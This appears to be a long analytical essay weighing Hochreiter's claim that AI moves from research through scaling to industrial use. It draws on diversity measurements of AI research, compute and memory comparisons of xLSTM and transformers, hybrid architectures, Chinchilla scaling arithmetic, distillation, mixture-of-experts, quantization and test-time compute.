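In 2017 DARPA, the American defence research agency, divided AI into three waves by how systems get their knowledge and what they can do with it. Bolander (2019), in *What is AI*, summarises them as handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and contextual adaptation. XCON belongs to handcrafted knowledge because people wrote its rules. The cheque reader and LSTM belong to statistical learning because they found patterns in data. Contextual adaptation combines learning with explicit reasoning, so a system can also explain its results.

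Bolander doesn't date the start or end of each wave, and his examples show the waves overlapping. In 2019 he still placed commercial chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa in the handcrafted knowledge wave, while GPT-2, a language model from the same year, belonged to the statistical learning wave. Industrial use can happen in any wave, so it is not a separate wave in this scheme.

Another common account divides AI history into summers, when money and enthusiasm are plentiful, and winters, when both decline. Senator dates the first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980 and the second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, with the expert-systems boom in between. The present boom grew out of advances in computer vision in 2012 and the invention of the transformer in 2017.

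These breaks depend on expectations at least as much as on technology. Investors gave up on expert systems because the systems were brittle, expensive to maintain and unable to learn, but the rules survived as a feature of Oracle's databases and other business software. A technology can therefore lose its investors while it becomes an ordinary industrial tool.

| Division | What defines a phase | Where the breaks fall | What comes next |
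|---|---|---|---|
| Hochreiter | The main kind of work and the variety of methods | No date for the start of scaling; industrial use just beginning in 2024–2026 | Industrial use |
| Sutskever | How people try to improve AI | About 2020 and 2025 | Research with far more compute |
| DARPA | How a system gets and uses knowledge | No dates in Bolander's summary | Learning combined with reasoning |
| Summers and winters | Money and expectations | Mid-1970s, 1980, late 1980s and mid-1990s | A new winter, a soft landing or a boom that proves justified |

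Dividing the history by training compute would put the breaks in different places again. These schemes measure different things, so none is wrong, but only Hochreiter's has industrial use as its third phase. Anyone who concludes from it that an industrial phase is due needs a reason to prefer his scheme.

### Weaker versions of the claim

The early uses show that research, scaling and industrial use were not separate periods for the field as a whole, but Hochreiter's claim is hedged and can be read less strictly.

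He could mean that each family of methods goes through the phases on its own timetable, in which case XCON is irrelevant to the history of neural networks. LSTM fits this version fairly well, because Google enlarged it and put it to industrial use about two decades after its invention, although xLSTM later enlarged it again. Convolutional networks fit badly, because they were used to read cheques in the 1990s, before their large-scale success with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. Even AlexNet needed only two GPUs, by Sutskever's account.

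This version predicts that transformers, now that developers have scaled them, will spread through industry in forms adapted to particular jobs. That is plausible, but the maturity of transformers is no evidence that industry will prefer Hochreiter's own xLSTM products. If xLSTM counts as a new family, it is still young and may have most of its scaling ahead of it. If it counts as a continuation of LSTM, the family has gone back from industrial use to scaling.

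The phases might also repeat. Expert systems had an industrial phase in the 1980s and LSTM had one in the 2010s, and both times researchers then moved on to something else. This version fits every case so far and is compatible with Sutskever's return to research. It predicts that the coming industrial phase will end too, and that another round of research and scaling will follow. A company that skipped the last race for scale might then face a new one.

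The most defensible version of the three-phase account defines each phase by the activity that takes up most of the field's effort. XCON and Google Translate are consistent with this version, because a field can put most of its effort into research while some companies make money from the results. But how effort is measured affects whether the phases came in that order.

Senator's counts of conference papers are one possible way to test this order. AAAI, a leading AI conference, had 1 paper with large language models in the title in 2022, 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. At its sister conference on applications, reports of language models in use first appeared in 2025, when they made up four of the nine papers on deployed systems. Research therefore came about a year before reported use, which agrees with Hochreiter's order. With expert systems there was hardly any gap. The first AAAI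 conference, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" in the title, and Digital had been using the expert system R1 since January of that year.

Paper titles are a poor guide to what companies are doing, though. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, before nearly all of these papers on language models, which means much of the academic interest followed a successful product. Measuring spending or engineers' time instead could put the same change in a different year.

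Whatever the measure, this version predicts that adapting AI to particular jobs will take a growing share of the field's effort, and making general models bigger a shrinking share. It does not predict that scaling will stop or even slow down. Suppose companies spend equal amounts on both today, and spending on adaptation then triples while spending on larger models doubles. Most of the spending would then go to industrial use, as Hochreiter expects, but keeping up with competitors in scale would cost twice as much as before.

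## The variety of methods in each phase

Hochreiter's second claim is that the variety of methods is high in basic research, low in scaling and medium in industrial use. Entropy, which Frenken and Nuvolari calculated for steam engines, can also measure variety in AI. Converting the entropy into a number of methods makes it easier to interpret.

### The effective number of methods

For AI, the shares in the entropy formula are the shares of all work that use each method. If the entropy is H, the effective number of methods is exp(H), or e raised to the power H. This is how many equally common methods would have the same entropy. With four methods in use, the result depends on their shares:

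- If each has 25 per cent of the work, the effective number is 4.
- If the shares are 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent, it is about 1.8.
- If the shares are 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, it is about 3.0.

Hochreiter's account predicts roughly this sequence. A plain count would miss it, because there are four methods each time.

It is difficult to decide what counts as one method. Suppose the method with 85 per cent comes in five versions with 17 per cent each. Counting the versions separately raises the effective number from 1.8 to about 7.1, although nobody has changed what they are doing. The result also depends on the unit of work. A count of papers gives a student project the same weight as the largest language model, so variety can be high when measured by papers but low when measured by spending.

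### What researchers have measured

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, started with the 1.84 million papers on arXiv, a public research archive, up to August 2020. They selected the papers in the core AI categories and papers from other fields that used the same technical terms unusually often. An algorithm then grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and they removed the vague topics, leaving 557.

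The study measured diversity in three ways. Measures of balance, such as entropy, depend on how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The Rao–Stirling index also accounts for how different the topics are, so two closely related topics add less than two unrelated ones. The Weitzman measure uses only the differences between topics and ignores how many papers each has. On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman measure also mostly rose, but levelled off earlier. The results were broadly similar with a wider definition of AI, a different topic algorithm and equal numbers of papers from each year, although diversity declined in some of these versions.

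The transformer dates from 2017, so the stagnation begins at about the time Hochreiter's scaling phase should. But he expects little variety in that phase, and the topics were still almost as varied as they had ever been. His best reply is that the variety of topics doesn't measure the variety of methods, because some of the topics were techniques but others were subjects such as privacy or pandemics. Topics linked to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, lost ground to computer vision and language, where deep learning had done best. AI may therefore have spread to more subjects while relying on fewer methods.

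A more recent measurement seems to support Hochreiter more. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, extracted keywords from 7.18 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all uses. It barely changed until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. However, AI's share of the papers also grew in those years, from 40 to over 55 per cent, so some of the narrowing may reflect computer scientists moving into AI rather than less variety within AI. Lu and colleagues also found that AI was producing more new ideas than the rest of computer science, counting each new noun that came into regular use as an idea.

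Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the data that run furthest into Hochreiter's third phase. In *Paper Espresso*, they used a language model to label 13,388 papers that were popular on the developer site Hugging Face between May 2023 and April 2026. The monthly entropy of the topics stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 (2^7.9) equally common topics. That number is too high because the model chose its own labels, so "VLMs" and "vision-language models" counted as two topics. The trend is more informative, and it is flat. Du and colleagues conclude that research is broadening, but a flat trend shows only that variety held steady, whereas Hochreiter's account predicts a rise.

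Code is a more direct record of methods than topics are. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025) traced copied building blocks of neural networks through 55,997 public software projects. Transformer blocks spread rapidly in language projects from 2018 and later moved into computer vision and image generation. The study's entropy score, which measures how many fields share the same block, rose from 0.157 in 2017 to 0.485 in 2024. This suggests that methods were becoming more uniform across fields. Du and colleagues saw the same movement in papers on image generators, where transformers were replacing an older design.

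Evidence from code gives some support to the claim that variety falls during scaling, and evidence from topics gives less. None of these studies measured how industrial companies divide their work among methods, so the predicted rise in variety from low to medium is untested.

### Why scaling narrows the choice of methods

Klinger and colleagues list several economic reasons why one technology tends to crowd out others. A technique costs much less to reuse than to develop. As more people adopt it, chip makers, programmers and teachers invest in it, which makes it more attractive to the next user. Luck also plays a part. The main ideas behind deep learning were decades old when graphics chips, designed for video games, made them practical in the 2010s. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a "hardware lottery". A researcher who keeps working on an unpopular method may help the field,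 but most of the benefit goes to other people.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that shared tools and benchmarks have concentrated work on models that predict one token after another. The paper calls this concentration understandable but says it slows progress.

Variety could return if AI gains users whose needs the standard method doesn't meet, as happened when textile mills began to buy steam engines. Klinger and colleagues note, for example, that advertising has plenty of data for deep learning but education has much less, and that medical decisions are a poor fit for systems nobody can inspect.

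Industrial involvement doesn't guarantee variety, though. When Klinger and colleagues compared samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, research involving companies was less diverse than the rest on all three measures. Most of the companies with the largest output were technology firms such as Google and Microsoft, so the result may not apply to factories, although the top 15 included Bosch and Siemens. MIT, Stanford and other leading American universities were also among the institutions with the narrowest research relative to their output.

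### The cost of attention and of recurrence

Hochreiter's own candidate for greater variety is the recurrent network, and the case for it is mainly about cost. In an attention layer, a transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it goes through three steps:

1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token so far, which gives each of them a relevance score.
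2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the values of all those tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

The nth token needs n comparisons, so a text of T tokens needs T(T + 1)/2, or about T²/2. If the lists have d numbers each, a comparison takes about 4d FLOP, half for the score and half for the weighted sum, so the whole text takes about 2dT² FLOP.

The layer that xLSTM mostly uses, called mLSTM, also computes a query, a key and a value, but it stores them in a grid of numbers, C, whose size never changes. For each token t it updates the grid as follows:

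C_t = f_t C_{t−1} + i_t k_t v_tᵀ

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, and the input gate i sets how strongly it writes the new key k and value v into the grid. The layer then reads the memory by multiplying it by the query. A grid of a × b numbers takes about 6ab FLOP per token at any position in the sequence, so the total FLOP grows in proportion to T.

The operation counts in the appendix of *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) can be used to calculate how much computation is saved by replacing attention with recurrence. Each layer of the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM has eight grids of 256 × 512 numbers, which take about 6.3 million FLOP per token. Standard attention of the same width takes more than that once the context exceeds 384 tokens, and at 8,192 tokens it takes 134 million, about 21 times as much. But a model of this size also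 needs about 440 million FLOP per layer to multiply each token by its parameters, so recurrence saves only about a fifth of the computation per token at a context of 8,192 tokens, and more than four-fifths at 131,072.

Memory differs in a similar way. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the text. The memory of the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM stays at 134 megabytes, enough to hold the keys and values of 128 tokens in a transformer of similar size. The xLSTM has to fit everything it retains from a long document into that space.

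### How well xLSTM performs

In the 2024 paper that introduced xLSTM, Hochreiter's group trained xLSTM models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each. The group trained three other kinds of model on the same data: a Llama-style transformer, the recurrent network RWKV-4, and Mamba, a state-space model. Like recurrent networks, state-space models carry forward a fixed-size memory, which they update by a simple linear rule. The group compared the models by perplexity. A perplexity of 9 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones. At the largest size, xLSTM scored 8.89, Mamba 9.14 and the transformer 9.44.

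The paper also introduced a second type of layer, sLSTM, which feeds its output at each step back into its gates so that it can track a changing state. In one test, models had to decide whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), a network of sLSTM layers scored 1.0, a network of mLSTM layers 0.04 and the transformer 0.03. But sLSTM has to process text one token at a time, so it can't take full advantage of GPUs, which are fast because they do many calculations at once.

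In *xLSTM 7B*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) enlarged the design to 7 billion parameters and trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens. To make training fast enough, they used only mLSTM layers, dropped several other parts and put what remained into the standard transformer block. In a test with 1.4 billion parameters, the new version trained 3.5 times as fast as the old one, and its perplexity rose only from 12.46 to 12.68. It could also use existing techniques for spreading transformers over many chips. The pressures that favour a standard design thus affected xLSTM too, and it became more like a transformer as it grew.

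The change had a drawback. In an April 2026 report on a talk by Hochreiter, Netural (2026), a digital agency whose chief executive also runs NXAI, listed state tracking among the advantages of NXAI's xLSTM approach. The test with odd and even numbers suggests that this advantage depends on sLSTM layers, which the 7-billion-parameter model doesn't have.

That model's average score on six standard tests was a middling 0.260, compared with 0.241 for Llama 2 7B, 0.275 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.379 for Qwen2.5-7B. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues point out that several competitors had much more training data, and they believe that better data would close the gap. Running on one GPU for a single user, xLSTM generated text about 50 per cent faster than Mamba and was also faster than the Llama models. Its limited memory was a weakness on texts well beyond its training length. A version trained on texts of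 up to 32,000 tokens averaged only 20 per cent on retrieval and tracking tasks at 131,000 tokens.

The scaling-law study is better evidence about the design because Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained both types of model on the same data. They compared 380 runs of xLSTM with 292 of a transformer. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and each run used up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. For any given training compute, xLSTM predicted text better. Given a 16,000-token prompt, it produced its first token 30 to 50 per cent sooner than a transformer of the same size.

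The best xLSTM for a given amount of training compute was also larger than the best transformer, because its layers needed less computation and so left more for extra parameters.

The study has limits that matter for Hochreiter's claim that xLSTM outperforms transformers in many cases. It compared xLSTM with the Llama 2 design of 2023, which lacks the mixture-of-experts layers that let newer models use only some of their parameters per token. The training comparison measured only how well the models predict text, not how well they perform tasks. The transformer's error also fell slightly faster as training compute grew, with exponents of 0.047 to 0.050 compared with 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM. The difference is small, but if it is real, xLSTM's lead would shrink in much larger models. Two of Hochreiter's four co-authors are also affiliated with NXAI.

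### Hybrid models

By 2026 several developers of large language models had adopted recurrent layers, but few had given up attention. Most built hybrids, in which most layers have a fixed-size memory and a few use attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models made mainly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers. NVIDIA reports that they produce more tokens per second than mixture-of-experts transformers of similar size. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) follows the same design.

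Hybrid models keep some attention layers to improve recall. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared models with different proportions of attention and fixed-memory layers. The proportion hardly affected general language ability, but models without attention scored 0.1 to 0.35 on a test of finding information in long texts, compared with about 0.42 for a full transformer. Most designs with three fixed-memory layers for every attention layer came close to the transformer's score or exceeded it.

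According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the teams behind the Kimi, Qwen and OLMo Hybrid models independently chose this three-to-one ratio. In the Kimi team's tests it gave a perplexity of 5.65, compared with 5.66 for equal numbers of each layer, 5.70 for seven to one and 5.77 for attention alone. These differences are small, and the main advantage over equal numbers is that half as many layers need memory that grows with the text.

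Whether hybrids count as new variety depends on how one defines a method. Suppose that of ten models, six are transformers, three are hybrids and one is purely recurrent. Counting hybrids as a separate method gives an effective number of methods of about 2.5. Counting them as transformers gives 1.4. If each hybrid has three-quarters recurrent layers and one-quarter attention layers, dividing it between recurrent models and transformers in that proportion gives 1.9.

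There are good reasons to treat them as variants. Hybrids keep most of the transformer's structure and learn by predicting the next token, usually on the same GPUs. Even pure xLSTM shares a lot with other designs. When Hochreiter's group converted an old LSTM into xLSTM step by step, perplexity fell from 2,418 to 26 once they had put it into a modern deep-network structure. Adding xLSTM's own inventions, a new type of gate and the larger memory, then roughly halved it to 13.5. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) also shows that mLSTM, the part of xLSTM with the larger memory, is a special case of a general formula for networks with a fixed-size memory.

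On the other hand, hybrid models replace most of the attention layers, which changes how computation grows with input length and what a model can remember. These differences matter to someone choosing a model for a robot or other machine, so by that standard hybrids add modestly to the variety of methods. Klinger and colleagues' Rao–Stirling index would suit this case because it takes into account how much methods differ.

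Even if hybrids count as new, they are weak evidence for an industrial phase. Developers of general language models created them to handle long texts with fewer computing resources, which looks more like a continuation of scaling. The designs are also already converging. *FG²-GDN* (2026) adopts Kimi's three-to-one arrangement and changes only the fixed-memory layer. Abernathy and Utterback's theory of dominant designs predicts this kind of convergence, whereas Hochreiter expects variety to grow.

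### The bitter lesson

In the NeurIPS abstract of 2024, Hochreiter expected greater variety to help AI overcome the "bitter lesson". Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", with a wide lead over the alternatives. He based this on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build human knowledge into their systems.
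2. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying for the researcher.
3. In the long run, progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computation to search and learning.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount.

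The bitter lesson doesn't require a single architecture. Sutton's essay doesn't mention transformers, and a field with ten different general learning methods would be consistent with it. Variety could therefore return even if the bitter lesson holds.

To overcome Sutton's bitter lesson, someone would have to show that a method with built-in knowledge of its subject stays ahead of general methods as computation grows. A lead today would not be enough, because Sutton grants that such methods do better at first. For example, a model with the physics of a turbine built into it would have to keep outperforming general forecasting models through several generations of chips. The lesson could also become less applicable if computation stopped getting cheaper, since it depends on that trend.

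Hochreiter could make a more promising argument from factories. A controller inside a machine has fixed power and memory, and building in knowledge may be the best way to use them. But this would only limit where the lesson applies, without refuting it, and the limit would shift whenever the manufacturer installed a better chip.

xLSTM is not evidence against the bitter lesson. It is a general method that learns from data, and Hochreiter's group argues for it by showing that it makes better use of a given amount of computation as models grow. That is the kind of progress Sutton recommends. The same applies to TiRex, which learned from time series in many different fields and can forecast a customer's data without further training. If xLSTM replaced the transformer everywhere, the bitter lesson would have one more example.

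## How a smaller model can match a larger one

A company that wants a cheaper language model can replace the transformer with xLSTM, or it can use a transformer with fewer parameters that performs as well as a larger one. The methods for making such a transformer matter for Hochreiter's fifth claim, that the industrial phase favours efficient, specialised models. Some take more training compute than the larger model did, and others need a powerful model that has already been trained to learn from, so industrial users of small models may still depend on scaling.

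### Parameters and training data

The rules for counting computation, 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it, come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They leave out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, puts attention at less than 10 per cent of total computation for the models of that time, but attention's share is much larger on long texts.

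Kaplan's team also worked out how to divide training compute between parameters and data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, building ever larger models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each about 3.2-fold for ten times the compute.

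DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and it did better on a wide range of tests. It also needed only about a quarter of the computation per token to run. The smaller model took no extra training compute only because Gopher had far too many parameters for its amount of training data, an imbalance that developers could correct only once.

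Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and normally shrinks as training nears its end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and measured results partway through, when the learning rate was still too high for a finished model. Short training runs therefore looked worse than they should have. Most of the models in the 2020 study were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

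### The loss formula

The trade between parameters and data follows from a formula for the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so lower is better. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A developer can make up for using fewer parameters by training on more data.

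The constants that Hoffmann's team originally published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the error worse. The old constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The corrected constants agree with Chinchilla:

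L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### Halving a model with 70 billion parameters

For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the parameter term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, which gives a loss of 1.974. Halving the parameters to 35 billion raises the parameter term to 0.1037. The loss then stays the same only if the data term falls to 0.0530. That term shrinks slowly as data grows, so this takes 2.6 times as many tokens, or about 3.65 trillion.

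Training the smaller model costs 6 × 35 billion × 3.65 trillion, or 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 30 per cent more than the larger one. It then saves 70 billion FLOP on every token it generates. The extra training pays for itself after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which would take about eight months at 10 billion tokens a day. Halving the model again is far more expensive:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per generated token | Generated tokens needed to repay the extra training |
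|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion | – |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 35 billion | 24 trillion |

By this formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match the 70-billion-parameter model with any amount of data, because its parameter term alone is larger than the 70-billion-parameter model's two terms combined.

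These results are sensitive to the constants. With the unrounded original constants, halving the model would cut training compute by about 8 per cent instead of raising it by 30, because those constants imply that Chinchilla was too large for its data. The corrected constants are more reliable because they fit the data better and agree with Hoffmann's two other methods of estimating the best ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice on proportions holds up well.

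The last row of the table is probably too optimistic. It assumes nearly 1,700 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's team mostly trained models on fewer than 100. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict. Newer formulas may do better. On one set of training runs in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times as large as a newer formula's when predicting larger models, and about twice as large when predicting longer training.

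### Small models that took more training than GPT-3

In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens with 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 2.3 times as much as GPT-3, though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. If both had used the same data and design, the corrected formula would predict almost the same loss, 2.01 for GPT-3 and 2.02 for Llama 3 8B.

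Llama 3 8B is one of several small models trained heavily for their size. According to *UberWeb* (2026), Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Meta trained its small models on more tokens per parameter with each generation, from about 143 for the first Llama 7B to 286 for Llama 2 7B and 1,875 for Llama 3 8B, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

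Developers call this overtraining. The name is misleading because the model keeps improving. However, a larger model would have made better use of the same training compute. When Meta (2024) released Llama 3, it wrote that larger models could match the small ones with less training compute, but that people generally prefer small models because they are much more efficient to run.

Whether the trade makes sense depends on how much people will use the model. Sardana and colleagues minimised the sum of training and inference compute, 6ND + 2N × D_inf, where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process in use. A developer who wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters, and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens, could cut total compute by 28 per cent by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. To match a 7-billion-parameter model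 that will process only 100 billion tokens, the best choice is only slightly smaller, at 6 billion parameters. They used the original constants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

This helps explain why the leading laboratories shrank their models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the best models of late 2024 were roughly a tenth the size of GPT-4. He attributed this partly to inference, which became a much larger share of the cost after ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought a rush of customers. His other reasons were the move from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's, distillation, synthetic data and longer reasoning.

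Unlike a company with millions of chatbot users, a factory may never process enough tokens for a smaller model to save as much compute as its longer training requires. The factory may still need a small model to fit the hardware in its machines. In that case, the longer training reduces total compute only if many factories share the same model.

### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a "student" model learns from an already trained "teacher" model. Ordinary training shows a model only which token came next, while a teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so the student can learn more from each example.

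Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, broke the cost into parts. With the simple rules for counting FLOP, the total is roughly:

6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher. D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second for running the teacher on the student's data, and the third for training the teacher.

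Suppose a teacher of Chinchilla's size trains a student with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10²³ and training the teacher took 5.9 × 10²³. Training the student accounts for only about 5 per cent of the total, so a developer who reports only the student's training compute understates the total by a factor of almost twenty.

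Distillation can still save compute, because one teacher can serve many students. Busbridge's team trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out when it does. Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of student compute, which was higher for larger students. With enough data, ordinary training always catches up. The advantage also required a teacher that already existed or had other uses, so ordinary training is the better choice for someone who needs a single small model and has no teacher.

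A better teacher can produce a worse student, because beyond a certain point the student can no longer imitate the teacher well. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues also warn that a student inherits its teacher's biases even if its own training data has none.

The teacher is usually larger than the student, but it doesn't have to be. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used distillation to combine skills instead of shrinking a model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the laboratory first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained one general model to imitate them all. The specialised models were a step towards a general one, which is the reverse of the direction Hochreiter's account would suggest.

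More often, small models depend on large ones. Meta used its flagship Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, to improve the smaller models in the later stages of their training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Training the flagship took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 50 times as much as training Llama 3 8B.

A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can instead train the student on synthetic data, meaning high-quality examples that the larger model writes. Writing 1 trillion training tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or ten times that if the developer keeps only the best tenth of what the model writes. Erdil points out that synthetic data lets laboratories spend more compute on each training token without adding parameters.

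A larger model is not needed if a system can generate useful examples itself. Erdil compares this to AlphaGo, which learned from games it played against itself. Generating such examples is easiest when a program can check the result, as in Go, where the rules determine who has won.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts and leaves the rest idle. The model can therefore store a great deal while using only a fraction of its parameters at a time.

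Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token. They compared it with an ordinary dense model, which uses all of its 6.1 billion parameters for each token. Both were trained on the same 1 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better on a range of tests and used less than a seventh of the compute.

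The mixture-of-experts model has about a seventh as many active parameters as the dense model but nearly three times as many in total, so whether it is smaller depends on which parameters one counts. All of them must be stored, because the router may send the next token to any expert. At two bytes per parameter, the mixture-of-experts model takes up 35 gigabytes and the dense model about 12. It needs less computation to train and run but more memory, which suits a data centre much better than a small device inside a machine.

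This saving doesn't depend on having a larger model first. Tian and colleagues concluded from more than 300 training runs that the advantage grows as the share of active experts falls and the training budget rises. Clark and colleagues had found in 2022 that the benefit shrinks in very large models, but Hoffmann's team noted that Clark's team trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have understated the benefit. If Tian's team is right, developers with the largest budgets gain the most from this saving.

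### Lower numerical precision

Developers have commonly stored each parameter in 16 bits, but 8 or even 4 can be enough. Rounding parameters to fit in fewer bits is called quantization. A 70-billion-parameter model stored with 4 bits per parameter takes 35 gigabytes, half as much as a 35-billion-parameter model with 16 bits. When memory is the main constraint, quantizing a large model can therefore be better than training a smaller one.

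Quantization does not change the number of parameters or, by the usual count, the number of FLOP. It can make each operation more efficient, but only if the chip supports it. DeepSeek stores the expert parameters in its V4 models with 4 bits each, but reports that today's hardware has the same peak speed when multiplying these as when multiplying 8-bit numbers. Future chips could in theory be a third more efficient at this. Until then, quantization mainly saves memory.

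Lower numerical precision makes a model somewhat less accurate. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) describes training at lower precision as equivalent to having fewer parameters. Rounding a model's weights after training also harms smaller models more, so the savings from a small model and from low precision do not fully add up. A model trained at low precision loses less from later rounding because it has already adapted to small errors.

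Training with 4 bits has become practical too. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens, and its results stayed close to those of an 8-bit version, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared several methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters and found that some layers still need higher precision for the model to recover its accuracy.

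### Longer reasoning

A small model can also make up for its size by using more computation on each answer, either by writing out intermediate steps or by trying several times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the computation that a model with 70 billion uses for one. Suppose the large model solves half the problems of a certain kind. If the small model has a 10 per cent chance on each attempt, ten attempts raise its chance to 65 per cent. If it has a 5 per cent chance, ten attempts raise it to only 40 per cent, which is still below the large model's 50 per cent.

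The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. This is realistic for computer code that has to pass a test, but much less so for advice on repairing a machine.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) extended the Chinchilla formula to account for repeated attempts. They fitted the new formula to 106 models and found that the best choice for a fixed budget was a much smaller model, trained on far more data, than Chinchilla recommends. The models they then trained this way did better than models with Chinchilla's proportions at the same inference budget. The advantage remained after further training on particular tasks, although heavily overtrained models were harder to adapt. However, all the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the tasks were simple.

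Erdil expects the opposite when the inference budget is large. He thinks a larger model gains more from extra reasoning, because a small one may lose track of a long argument or miss the patterns needed for hard problems. Roberts and colleagues tested neither large models nor hard problems, so their results do not rule this out.

Learning to reason also increases the compute needed for training. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate each attempt at a problem and then learn from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts at least 8 FLOP per parameter for every token of an attempt, compared with 6 in ordinary training.

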